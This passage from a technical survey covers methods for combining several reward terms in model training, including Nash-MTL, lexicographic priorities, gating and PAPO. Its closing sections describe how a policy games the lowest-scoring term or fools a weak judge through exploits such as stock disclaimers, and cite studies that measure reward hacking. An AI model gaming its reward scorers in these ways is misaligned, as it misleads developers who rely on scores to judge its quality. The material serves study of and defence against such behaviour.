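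Counting the prompts on which one model's answer was better on both $U$ and $L$ compares the models without favouring either rule. On mathematics, the model trained on the product was better on both terms for 106 prompts and worse on both for 35, with 196 split. On safety, it was better on both for 220 and worse on both for 7, with 71 split. This suggests that the product helped the model learn, as it did on Acrobot, as well as changing the balance between the terms. Human raters also preferred the new model to earlier versions, but they did not rate the model trained on the linear combination.

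The product still leaves much room for terms within $U$, or within $L$, to compensate for one another. Safety and brevity both raise $U$, so a short answer can still make up for being unsafe unless safety has its own factor in the product.

### Bargaining over the update

Another use of Nash's idea is to multiply the improvements that an update brings to each term, instead of the terms' values. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* for networks that learn several tasks at once. The tasks are the players in the bargaining game, and if they reach no agreement, the parameters stay unchanged.

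For reward terms, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the average score on term $i$. A small update $\Delta$ then raises that score by about $g_i^\top \Delta$. Among updates up to a given length, the method, Nash-MTL, chooses the one that maximises

$$\sum_i \log\big(g_i^\top \Delta\big).$$

A longer update in a good direction improves every term, so the best update uses the full length allowed. At that point, the gradient of the objective must point the same way as $\Delta$ itself, since otherwise turning $\Delta$ slightly would do better:

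$$\sum_i \frac{1}{g_i^\top \Delta}\, g_i = \lambda \Delta .$$

So $\Delta$ is a weighted sum of the gradients, $\Delta = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$. If no gradient is a combination of the others, the weights must match on both sides. Setting $\lambda = 1$, which only fixes the length, gives $g_i^\top \Delta = 1/\alpha_i$. With the gradients as the columns of a matrix $G$, this is

$$G^\top G\,\alpha = 1/\alpha,$$

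where $1/\alpha$ means one over each weight. Navon and colleagues solve this equation numerically during training.

If the gradients are at right angles, the solution is $\alpha_i = 1/\lVert g_i \rVert$, so every gradient counts equally whatever its length. A term whose gradient conflicts with the others gets more weight. For example, if three gradients have length 1, with the first two at right angles and the third at 120 degrees to both, the third gets 28% more weight than each of the others.

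Maximising the product of the terms themselves gives a different update from Nash-MTL. The gradient of $\sum_i \log J_i$ is $\sum_i g_i / J_i$, so each term's gradient is weighted by the inverse of its current score, whereas the weights in Nash-MTL depend only on the gradients. If safety averages 0.3 and helpfulness 0.9, and their gradients have equal length, the product gives safety three times the weight of helpfulness, while Nash-MTL weights them equally.

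Using the current parameters as the fallback solves the problem of the zero point, since adding a constant to a score doesn't change its gradient. But the result now depends on where training starts. Every sufficiently small step raises all the terms, so none can fall, and this can leave the worst term low. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that safety starts at 0.3 and helpfulness at 0.8, and that the Pareto front is the line where they add up to 1.25. Nash-MTL can finish only where helpfulness is at least 0.8, which limits safety to 0.45. Maximizing either the product of the terms or their minimum would bring both to 0.625.

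On QM9's 11 molecular properties, a shared network trained with Nash-MTL did 62% worse than separate networks, while one trained on a plain sum of losses did 178% worse. Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses gave 78%. This method looks like a Nash product, but it multiplies losses instead of gains. It weights each task by one over its loss, so the task with the smallest loss gets the largest weight. If helpfulness and safety had losses of 0.1 and 0.7, it would weight helpfulness seven times as heavily. Its good result shows that ignoring the tasks' scales helps, but is no evidence for protecting the weakest task.

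On ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary training of a shared network and 90% for training a separate network for each task. A later reproduction got 80%, with a standard error of 13 points. The method needs one backward pass for every term, and took 40.7 seconds per episode instead of 7.3. Updating the weights on the terms only every hundredth step cut this to 7.9 seconds, with 87% success.

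### From equal weights to equal progress

Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, replace the logarithm with a function from network engineering, $x^{1-a}/(1-a)$, where $x$ is the improvement $g_i^\top \Delta$. (They write $\alpha$ for the parameter called $a$ here.) The same derivation leads to

$$G^\top G\, w = w^{-1/a}$$

for the weights $w$. At $a = 0$ the method, FairGrad, follows the plain sum. At $a = 1$ it has the same solution as Nash-MTL, and as $a$ grows it approaches the update whose smallest improvement is as large as possible.

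When the gradients are at right angles, $w_i = \lVert g_i \rVert^{-2a/(a+1)}$. The table shows the effect of this formula when one gradient is ten times as long as the other. It also gives the average loss of performance on two sets of photographs, relative to separate networks (a negative figure is a gain).

| $a$ | Weight on the short gradient, relative to the long one | Ratio of improvements, long to short | Rooms (NYUv2) | Streets (Cityscapes) |
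|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −2.8% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 22 | 4.6 | **−5.0%** | **3.9%** |
| 5 | 46 | 2.2 | −3.0% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 66 | 1.5 | −1.0% | 10.5% |

FairGrad did best on both datasets at an intermediate value of $a$, and moving closer to equal improvements made performance worse. But the differences are not large. FairGrad at $a = 1$ should take the same steps as Nash-MTL, yet the Nash-MTL paper reports −4.0% on NYUv2, so the choice of solver or chance can account for a difference of more than a percentage point.

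The extreme version of FairGrad protects the term that an update improves least. That term could be the one with the highest score, so even this version is not maximin.

### Stability near the Pareto front

The weights in Nash-MTL grow without limit as training approaches the Pareto front. For two gradients of length 1, both weights are $1/\sqrt{1+c}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. They equal 1 when the gradients are at right angles, 10 at $c = -0.99$ and 100 at $c = -0.9999$.

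The unscaled update $\Delta$ always has length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of terms. This follows from substituting $g_i^\top \Delta = 1/\alpha_i$ into $\Delta^\top \Delta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i^\top \Delta$, which gives $n$. Because the update keeps this length even where hardly any improvement is left, a fixed learning rate will eventually overshoot. Navon and colleagues avoid this in their convergence proof by using a step size that shrinks as the largest weight grows.

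Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give a simpler condition that covers many such methods. Write the update as $d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and suppose it harms no term, so that every $g_i^\top d \ge 0$. Then

$$\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^{\!\top} d \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i^\top d \;=\; \lVert d \rVert^2 ,$$

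because no $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1. Every step of suitable size thus improves the plain sum of the terms by an amount proportional to $\lVert d \rVert^2$. The sum can't improve forever, so $d$ must become small, and Hu and colleagues show that the smallest $\lVert d \rVert$ seen in $T$ steps falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Once $d$ is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point.

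Nash-MTL meets both conditions if its weights are divided by their total, since all its weights and improvements are positive. The division also makes the update shrink near the front, which the unscaled update does not do. But the theorem assumes exact gradients, and policy-gradient training has only noisy estimates. Near the front, where the gradients almost cancel, a small error in the estimated angle can change the unscaled weights greatly. For example, they grow tenfold when the cosine goes from −0.99 to −0.9999. Because of noise, an update that appears to help every term can also harm one of them.

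## Training with strict priorities among terms

A product of terms still lets a gain on one offset a loss on another, and maximin gives priority only to whichever term is currently lowest. A developer who wants safety to come first regardless of the scores needs lexicographic order. Strict lexicographic order is almost useless for training, because it considers helpfulness only when safety scores tie, and continuous scores hardly ever do. Using average scores has the same problem, because helpfulness would count only once average safety had stopped rising altogether, and a gradient estimated from samples is never exactly zero.

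### Tolerances, thresholds and constraints

There are three common ways to relax strict priorities. With a tolerance, policies count as tied on safety if they score within a set distance of the best achievable score. With a threshold, all scores above a fixed level count as tied. With a constraint, there is no ranking, and training maximises one term among the policies that keep the others above set levels.

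Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the first two with a journey. A tolerance means arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, and a threshold means arriving within 30 minutes. Only the threshold requires the developer to know in advance what is achievable. Suppose that average safety can reach 0.70 at most:

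| Repair | What it requires of safety | What happens to helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.05 | At least 0.65 | Maximised among these policies |
| Threshold of 0.60 | At least 0.60 | Maximised among these policies |
| Threshold of 0.80 | As high as possible, 0.70 | Only breaks exact ties at 0.70 |
| Constraint of 0.80 | At least 0.80 | No policy qualifies |

When a policy can meet all the thresholds at once, their order makes no difference, and a constrained optimization method finds the same policy as a lexicographic one. The order matters when no policy can meet every threshold. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a developer can then solve a series of constrained problems, starting with only the top term's threshold and adding the others in order of rank until no policy can meet all those included. With $K$ terms, this takes at most about $K$ rounds of training.

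A tolerance has to be measured from the best score, because pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three outputs have safety and helpfulness scores of (0.60, 0.9), (0.64, 0.6) and (0.68, 0.3), safety has priority, and safety differences of up to 0.05 count as ties. The first output ties with the second on safety and beats it on helpfulness, and the second beats the third in the same way. But the third beats the first because it is safer by 0.08. Measuring the tolerance from the best safety score, 0.68, excludes the first output, and the second wins because it is more helpful than the third.

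Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, applies constraints to language models with MOPO, a method that maximises a "primary" objective while keeping "secondary" ones above adjustable thresholds. Despite their name, the secondary objectives take precedence until they reach their thresholds.

### Multipliers that protect the higher-ranked terms

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a policy-gradient method with a tolerance. Suppose that training has already raised safety, the top term, to its best average $k_1$. The next problem is to maximise average helpfulness $J_2$ without letting average safety $J_1$ fall by more than a small tolerance $\tau$:

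$$\max_\theta J_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau.$$

The method attaches a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the constraint and alternates between two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta_2\big(\nabla J_2 + \lambda \nabla J_1\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(k_1 - \tau - J_1)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on safety that rises when average safety is below $k_1 - \tau$ and falls when it is above. If $k_1 = 0.70$ and $\tau = 0.01$, that threshold is 0.69. If a change to the policy raises helpfulness by 0.1 but lowers safety by 0.05, training no longer pushes the policy toward that change once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. A developer using a weighted sum would have had to guess this number. With a third term, the procedure repeats with two constraints and two multipliers.

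Solving these problems one after another would be slow, so Skalse and colleagues run them all at once with step sizes that shrink at different rates. The policy settles on the top term first, then the multiplier settles, then the policy settles on the second term, and so on down the ranking. Until a term has settled, its target $k$ simply follows its current score. For two terms, each update uses the weighted gradient

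$$(\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla J_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla J_2,$$

where $\beta_2/\beta_1$ shrinks towards zero. Step sizes of $\beta_1 = t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_2 = t^{-0.9}$ at update $t$ would satisfy the conditions, and their ratio is 0.06 after 10,000 updates and 0.016 after a million. Helpfulness still improves, because the safety gradient vanishes as safety reaches its best value, and even a small weight then decides where the policy moves. The steps on helpfulness also add up to infinity, so they can cover any distance, given enough time.

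The convergence theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the policy is a smooth function of its parameters, and that the estimates of future reward converge when the policy is held fixed. Under these assumptions, if the underlying algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for a single reward, the lexicographic version finds a near-optimal policy in the lexicographic sense. If the single-reward algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, the same is true of the lexicographic version.

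Skalse and colleagues prove that the assumptions hold in two cases. A simple actor-critic algorithm with finitely many states and linear value estimates reaches a local optimum, and PPO with two-layer networks reaches a global optimum up to an error that vanishes as the networks grow wider. Neither case covers language models. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent behaves safely while it is still learning.

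In randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. Three tests that ranked a safety cost above a performance reward gave mixed results. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone, the two policy-gradient versions kept the safety cost low but earned less reward than competing constraint methods. In a grid with dangerous squares, they earned more reward than any other method and were about as safe as most of them.

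The third test was driving through a busy junction, with a penalty of 1 per collision and a reward of 10 for arriving. No algorithm had many fewer collisions than a driver acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. Under maximin, a lowest term that cannot improve blocks training on the others, whereas the lexicographic algorithms move on to the next term in the ranking. But a developer who ranked collisions first might prefer training to stop with an error.

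Multipliers also have a practical weakness, because they push a higher-ranked term back up only after it has fallen. Agnihotri notes that such methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

### Value-based methods and gradient projection

In older, value-based lexicographic methods, the agent estimates the future total of each term for every action and then filters the actions. It keeps those whose estimate for the top term is good enough, compares the survivors on the second term, and so on. Skalse and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance $\tau$. They prove that it converges to a lexicographic optimum if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values, but that gap isn't known in advance. For larger tolerances, they bound the loss on the top term by $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\tau = 0.01$ and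 $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss could be as high as 1, because the agent can give up a little at every step.

Versions with thresholds have worse problems. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of later states, no longer holds. Earlier researchers had found that the method doesn't count rewards already received. If the threshold is a total of 10 and the agent has collected 8, actions worth a further 3 and a further 5 are equally good because both reach the threshold, but the method ranks the second higher because it compares only future rewards with the threshold.

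Tercan and Prabhu also found that in some tasks where the top term is reaching a goal and the lower terms judge the route, the agent never reaches the goal. This can happen when rewards are not discounted, because every move that leaves the goal reachable then has the same value for the top term. If the second term penalises rough ground on the way, the agent prefers to step back and forth on smooth ground, so it never arrives even though the goal remains reachable. Something similar may have happened to Skalse and colleagues' value-based agent in the grid with dangerous squares, where it was the safest of all the agents but earned no reward.

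Tercan and Prabhu's alternative is a policy gradient that trains the highest-ranked term still below its threshold and removes the part of the update that would harm the terms above it. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of safety, which has met its threshold, and $g_2$ that of helpfulness. If the two conflict, so that $g_1^\top g_2 < 0$, the simplest version replaces $g_2$ by

$$d = g_2 - \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1.$$

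This update is at right angles to $g_1$, so a small step along it leaves safety unchanged. A larger step can still lower safety because the gradient changes along the way. Tercan and Prabhu therefore let the developer choose a smaller angle between the update and $g_1$, which confines the update to a cone around $g_1$ and makes safety rise slightly. The table gives the gains per unit of step size when both gradients have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart.

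| Update | Gain in safety | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient alone | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Projected to 90 degrees from the safety gradient | 0 | 0.75 |
| Projected to 80 degrees | 0.13 | 0.59 |

Projection prevents a harmful update, whereas a multiplier corrects for it afterwards. If the helpfulness gradient points exactly opposite to the safety gradient, making it perpendicular by projection leaves nothing, so helpfulness gets no training, as the ranking requires. Nash-MTL is also meant to find updates that harm no term, but it treats all terms alike, so a low-ranked term can block an update that would help safety. Under projection, only higher-ranked terms can block an update.

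Tercan and Prabhu tested the method on small benchmark problems, including ones where the value-based versions fail. The method needs a separate gradient for every term, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Noise is also a problem, because a projection based on a badly estimated safety gradient protects the wrong direction.

### Preference pairs that put harmlessness first

For language models, a developer can build the priority order into the training data instead. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. It then uses these answers and scores to write an improved answer, which it also scores. In each pair, the preferred answer is the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if they tie on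 harmlessness. Whole-number scores often tie, so rounding acts as a tolerance for small differences in harmlessness.

Two filters remove unreliable data. One keeps a prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores, and the other discards prompts whose scores vary too much or not at all. The method then fine-tunes the model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total score.

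Both the first filter and the weights reduce the influence of the ranking. Because the improved answer must be better on both scores, any sensible rule would rank every pair that contains it the same way. The two scores can conflict only in pairs of original answers. The weights depend on the plain sum of the scores. An answer with scores of (9, 3) is preferred to one with (7, 5), but both total 12, so the pair has a weight of zero.

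Huang and colleagues prove that a weighted sum reproduces the ranking if the weight on harmlessness is large enough. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, any weight above 9 suffices. The rest of the proof concerns a squared loss that uses this sum as its target, but they train with a different loss.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, was trained on prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, and GPT-4o scored its answers. For comparison, the same model was also trained on pairs ranked by weighted sums.

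| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted sum, 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted sum, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Criticism (an earlier method) | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA matches the 9:1 sum on harmlessness and beats it by almost a point on helpfulness. Priority cannot explain this difference, because on whole-number scores from 1 to 10 the 9:1 sum ranks answers as SPA does, except that it ties two answers when one is more harmless by one point and less helpful by nine. The gain must come from the improved answers, the filters or chance. The harmlessness scores of the weighted sums also do not rise steadily with the weight on harmlessness, which suggests a lot of noise.

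On a different set of prompts (WildGuard), the model trained on SafeRLHF became more harmless (9.29, up from 8.22) but less helpful (5.26, down from 6.11). A strict priority permits this tradeoff, and developers should expect it when the two terms conflict.

### Paying for a lower term only when the higher one passes

A gate is simpler. It pays the reward for a lower term only if the higher term has reached a threshold. Liu and colleagues used one after finding that a lower weight on length did little to stop a model from favouring short answers over correct ones. With equal weights, the totals change as follows:

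| Output | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

The gate gives every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one. It also stops the model from earning reward for short wrong answers, which would otherwise be the easiest way to collect the length reward early in training.

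Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with and without the gate. The table shows the results on the competition test AIME.

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Plain | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Plain | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

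Without the gate, both methods lowered the model's accuracy on AIME. Only GDPO with the gate raised it. Adding the gate also led to more over-length answers, though still far fewer than before training. On four other mathematics benchmarks, both methods raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4 points even without the gate. Adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy on these benchmarks by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Adding it to GRPO did not raise accuracy on any of them.

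The gate, which gave the length reward only to correct answers, also made weights useful again. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

A gate can also prevent a model from collecting rewards for effort. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. The reward was 1 for a correct judgement plus up to 0.5 for choosing the right tools, and the tool reward was paid only if the judgement was correct. They then varied the reward:

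- With no reward for tools, the model stopped searching and guessed, and its judgements became less accurate.
- With the gate and twice the weight on tools, average accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 89.6% for the original reward, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- With the tool reward paid regardless of the judgement, the model searched far too much, both in training and in later tests.

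The gate therefore mattered more than the weight. Without it, a wrong judgement could still receive half a point, and when every judgement in a GRPO group was wrong, the tool reward was the only training signal.

### Preserving the sign of the main advantage

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) argues that gates discard information. If two answers are both wrong, a gate treats them as equal even if one is short and the other is rambling. Summing the rewards keeps the distinction but can let the other terms outweigh the main one. The paper's method, PAPO, aims to avoid both problems by combining advantages instead of rewards.

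Let $A_{\text{pri}}$ be an output's advantage on the primary term, such as correctness, and $A_{\text{aux}}$ its advantage on an auxiliary term, such as length, each normalised within the group. A sum gives

$$A_{\text{sum}} = A_{\text{pri}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}}.$$

If the two advantages have opposite signs and $\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|$ is larger than $|A_{\text{pri}}|$, the sum takes the sign of the auxiliary term. Training may then reinforce a wrong answer because it is short. Yuan and colleagues call this "advantage priority inversion". A smaller $\alpha$ makes it rarer, but advantage sizes vary between groups, so no fixed weight can prevent it entirely unless the auxiliary term becomes negligible.

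PAPO uses the sum when the two advantages agree in sign or one of them is zero. When they conflict, it uses

$$A_{\text{agg}} = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right],$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. The function tanh is close to its argument when the argument is small and approaches 1, without reaching it, when the argument is large. Under a weak conflict the formula therefore gives almost the same result as the sum. Under a strong one it shrinks the primary advantage towards zero but never past it.

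The following group of four answers shows how the rules differ. Two answers are correct but too long, one is wrong and short, and one is wrong and too long. The advantages are ±1 for correctness, and +1.73 or −0.58 for length. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined advantages are:

| Answer | Sum | Gate | PAPO | PAPO after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct, too long | +0.42 | +1.00 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
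| 2. Correct, too long | +0.42 | +1.00 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| 3. Wrong, short | **+0.73** | −1.00 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| 4. Wrong, too long | −1.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 | −1.67 |

Summing the rewards ranks the short wrong answer first. The gated length reward is zero for all four answers because none is both correct and short, so training pushes equally hard against both wrong answers. PAPO ranks the correct answers first, and still ranks the short wrong answer above the long one.

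The last column shows the advantages after PAPO's final step, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread. This gives answer 3 a positive advantage, so the update may make a wrong answer slightly more likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation can change signs, but they prove that it preserves order, so an answer with a negative primary advantage can never overtake one with a positive primary advantage. Order matters more than sign, because subtracting the same baseline from every output leaves the expected gradient roughly unchanged. For the same reason, giving answer 3 a positive advantage is a smaller problem with the sum than ranking it above answers 1 and 2.

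The guarantee covers only outputs on opposite sides of the group's average. If the primary term is pass/fail, the two sides are the passes and the failures. If it is graded, the auxiliary term can still reorder outputs on the same side. In the running example, with safety as the primary term, helpfulness as the auxiliary one and honesty left out, PAPO gives −0.45 for A (safety 0.3), +0.16 for B (0.6) and +0.53 for C (0.5), before normalisation. C ranks above B, although B is safer, because both are above the average safety of 0.47. PAPO in effect applies a threshold at the group's average, so if every output in a group is dangerous, the threshold is low and the outputs above it still count as good.

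#### Results

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, with correctness as the primary term and an 8,000-token limit as the auxiliary one. They also trained it to answer questions with as few tool calls as possible.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: within limit | Tool use: accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 1.40 |
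| GRPO on the sum | 51.0% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 0.25 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 0.33 |

On mathematics, the two sums shortened the answers and lowered average accuracy, as training without a gate did on AIME in Liu and colleagues' experiments. PAPO improved both length and accuracy. Some of the benchmarks are small, and seven extra problems out of 30 on AIME 2024 account for more than 40% of PAPO's lead over GRPO. In a second test, which sampled several answers per problem, PAPO was again more accurate than GRPO (60.0% against 52.5%), but fewer of its answers were within the length limit (89.9% against 96.9%). Part of PAPO's accuracy may therefore come from longer answers.

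The method also works with PPO, where each token has its own advantage. The two terms can agree at one token and conflict at another, so PAPO combines them token by token. A second network output predicts the auxiliary reward separately. In an ablation on mathematics, ordinary PPO reached 54.5%, adding the separate prediction raised this to 55.7%, and adding PAPO raised it to 61.1%. PAPO was also tested on two models that read images, with safety as the primary term and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. It produced the highest safety scores of the methods compared, and helpfulness stayed competitive.

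The experiments do not show whether PAPO is better than a gate. Yuan and colleagues describe GDPO as a representative gating method, but the version they trained normalises correctness and length separately and adds them with equal weights. The baselines did not include a length reward given only for correct answers, which worked very well for Liu and colleagues.

Whether a gate wastes useful information also depends on the terms. A short wrong answer to a mathematics problem at least takes less compute than a long one. But a more helpful dangerous answer may be worse than a less helpful one, because it gives better instructions for doing harm. PAPO, like any other lexicographic rule, ranks the more helpful of two equally unsafe answers higher. A gate gives neither answer credit for helpfulness, so gates are the better choice when the lower term has no value unless the higher one passes.

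### Unreachable and noisy top terms

The argument for strict priority is that high scores on lower-priority terms cannot compensate for a failure on a higher-priority one. Under a weighted sum, the unsafe output A regained first place once its helpfulness and honesty were high enough. Under the rule "safety at least 0.5, then helpfulness", no improvement on the other terms can put it back in first place. This is a strong reason to rank terms rather than weight them when a failure on one of them, such as safety, can harm someone who gains nothing from the model's other qualities.

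The main objection to strict priorities is that the top term can take up all of training. In one respect this is worse than starvation under maximin, which switches to another term when that term becomes the lowest. If the safety threshold is 0.95 and the current safety score is 0.90, a lexicographic rule gives helpfulness no weight, even if its score is only 0.2. If safety can't reach 0.95, helpfulness gets no weight for the whole of training.

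The repairs behave differently when the model cannot satisfy the top term. A tolerance measured from the best score so far lets training move on, as at the junction, but it does so whether the model has reached a true limit or is only learning slowly. With a gate, the model learns nothing from groups that contain no correct answer, which are 92% of groups of eight if each answer has a 1% chance of being correct. PAPO trains on the auxiliary term alone in such groups, because every primary advantage is zero. So on the hardest problems it rewards short wrong answers and may discourage the long attempts that could eventually succeed.

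Noise in the top scorer is easier to handle. Suppose two outputs are equally safe, but each safety score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Under strict order, chance always decides between them. With a tolerance of 0.05, chance decides about 8% of cases and helpfulness decides the rest. The tolerance should therefore be a few times larger than the scorer's typical error, which a developer can estimate by scoring the same outputs repeatedly or with several scorers. A wide tolerance also permits real losses of safety up to its width, so a noisy scorer limits how strict any priority can be.

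## How a policy games the lowest-scoring term

Under a lexicographic rule, the developer decides which term training serves first. Under maximin the scores decide, and the policy can influence the scores. It might therefore game the rule as follows:

1. Raising a term that isn't the lowest earns nothing, so the policy has no reason to inflate it.
2. All the pressure of training falls on the lowest term.
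3. That term may be low because of a harsh judge, an offset in its scale or noise, and not because the outputs are bad.
4. The cheapest way to raise it may be an exploit, such as a stock disclaimer.
5. Once the exploit has lifted it above the next-lowest term, that one binds and the process repeats.

A strict minimum has a real advantage over a weighted sum because inflating a high term doesn't raise the reward. Under a sum, the policy can raise its reward by fooling whichever scorer is easiest to fool, whatever that term's level. The smoothed minimum weakens this protection. At a temperature of 0.5, it gave each of output A's two high terms 19% of the weight, so inflating them would again raise the reward.

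Under GRPO, each output has its own lowest term, so the optimization pressure is less concentrated than the argument suggests. Nearly all of it falls on one scorer only if that scorer gives the lowest score to most outputs, as happens when one scorer grades more harshly than the others.

### Harsh judges, offsets and noise

Suppose the honesty judge marks every output 0.5 too low. Honesty then becomes the lowest term for B and C, and the ranking turns upside down:

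| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, fair honesty judge | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Minimum, harsh honesty judge | **0.3** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO advantage, harsh honesty judge | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

Training now favours A, the least safe of the three, even though the safety scores haven't changed. The same judge would do no harm under a weighted sum, because shifting one term by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

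Setting each term's zero at the reference model's score removes a constant offset, but it does not help with a term that is hard to raise. If the same amount of training gains 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.05 on safety, safety stays lowest and training keeps focusing on it, whether the model is struggling or the scorer rarely gives high scores. The problem is worse when terms directly conflict. If one term rewards long answers and another rewards short ones, no change raises both above zero, so the best policy under maximin is the reference model.

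Noise makes some term look bad even when none is. If ten terms all have a true score of 0.7 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the ten averages about 0.55. Errors that change every time the judge scores an answer only add noise to the advantages, because the policy can't learn to produce them. But it can learn to produce errors that depend on something in the text, such as its length or a familiar phrase.

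### How often a higher score is an exploit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a policy raises its score by fooling the judge, a separate language model that grades its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that the judge marked as met or unmet. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

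| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Most of the later gains were false with a weak judge, but with a strong judge the share of false gains was much lower and did not grow. The reward was a weighted sum, so these figures don't show whether concentrating on a single term makes exploits more common.

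A policy also has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study this by planting known biases in a judge, and they separate how easily a policy discovers a bias from how far it can exploit it. Maximin affects both for the lowest term, because a policy that happens to find an exploit there receives the full increase in reward, while exploiting any other term adds nothing.

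Under maximin, the policy keeps inflating whichever score is lowest until the lowest is one it cannot inflate. Suppose safety scores 0.3, honesty 0.6 and helpfulness 0.7, and the policy can inflate the first two scores but not the third. It inflates safety to 0.6, then safety and honesty together to 0.7, and stops there. The reward is now 0.7, but true safety is still 0.3 or lower. The helpfulness score limited how far the other two could rise but did not correct them.

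If all three scores had estimated *safety*, one accurate scorer would have kept the minimum at 0.3, however much the policy inflated the other two scores. So whether the minimum protects against a faulty scorer depends on whether the terms estimate the same thing.

### Several estimates of one quantity

Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of output $y$ and $L(y) = \min_i r_i(y)$ the lowest of several estimates of it. If at least one scorer does not overrate each output, then $L(y) \le q(y)$ everywhere. It need not be the same scorer each time. If $\hat y$ is the output with the highest $L$, it follows that

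$$q(\hat y) \;\ge\; L(\hat y) \;\ge\; L(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The true quality of the chosen output is at least as high as the best score that any output can get from its most sceptical judge. That score may be low if some judge is always far too sceptical, but the policy can't get a high reward for a bad output.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds: the minimum, the mean, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among them. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

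In tests that picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score never started to fall under the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did under the plain mean if the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the minimum reduced this overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, and its performance suffered.

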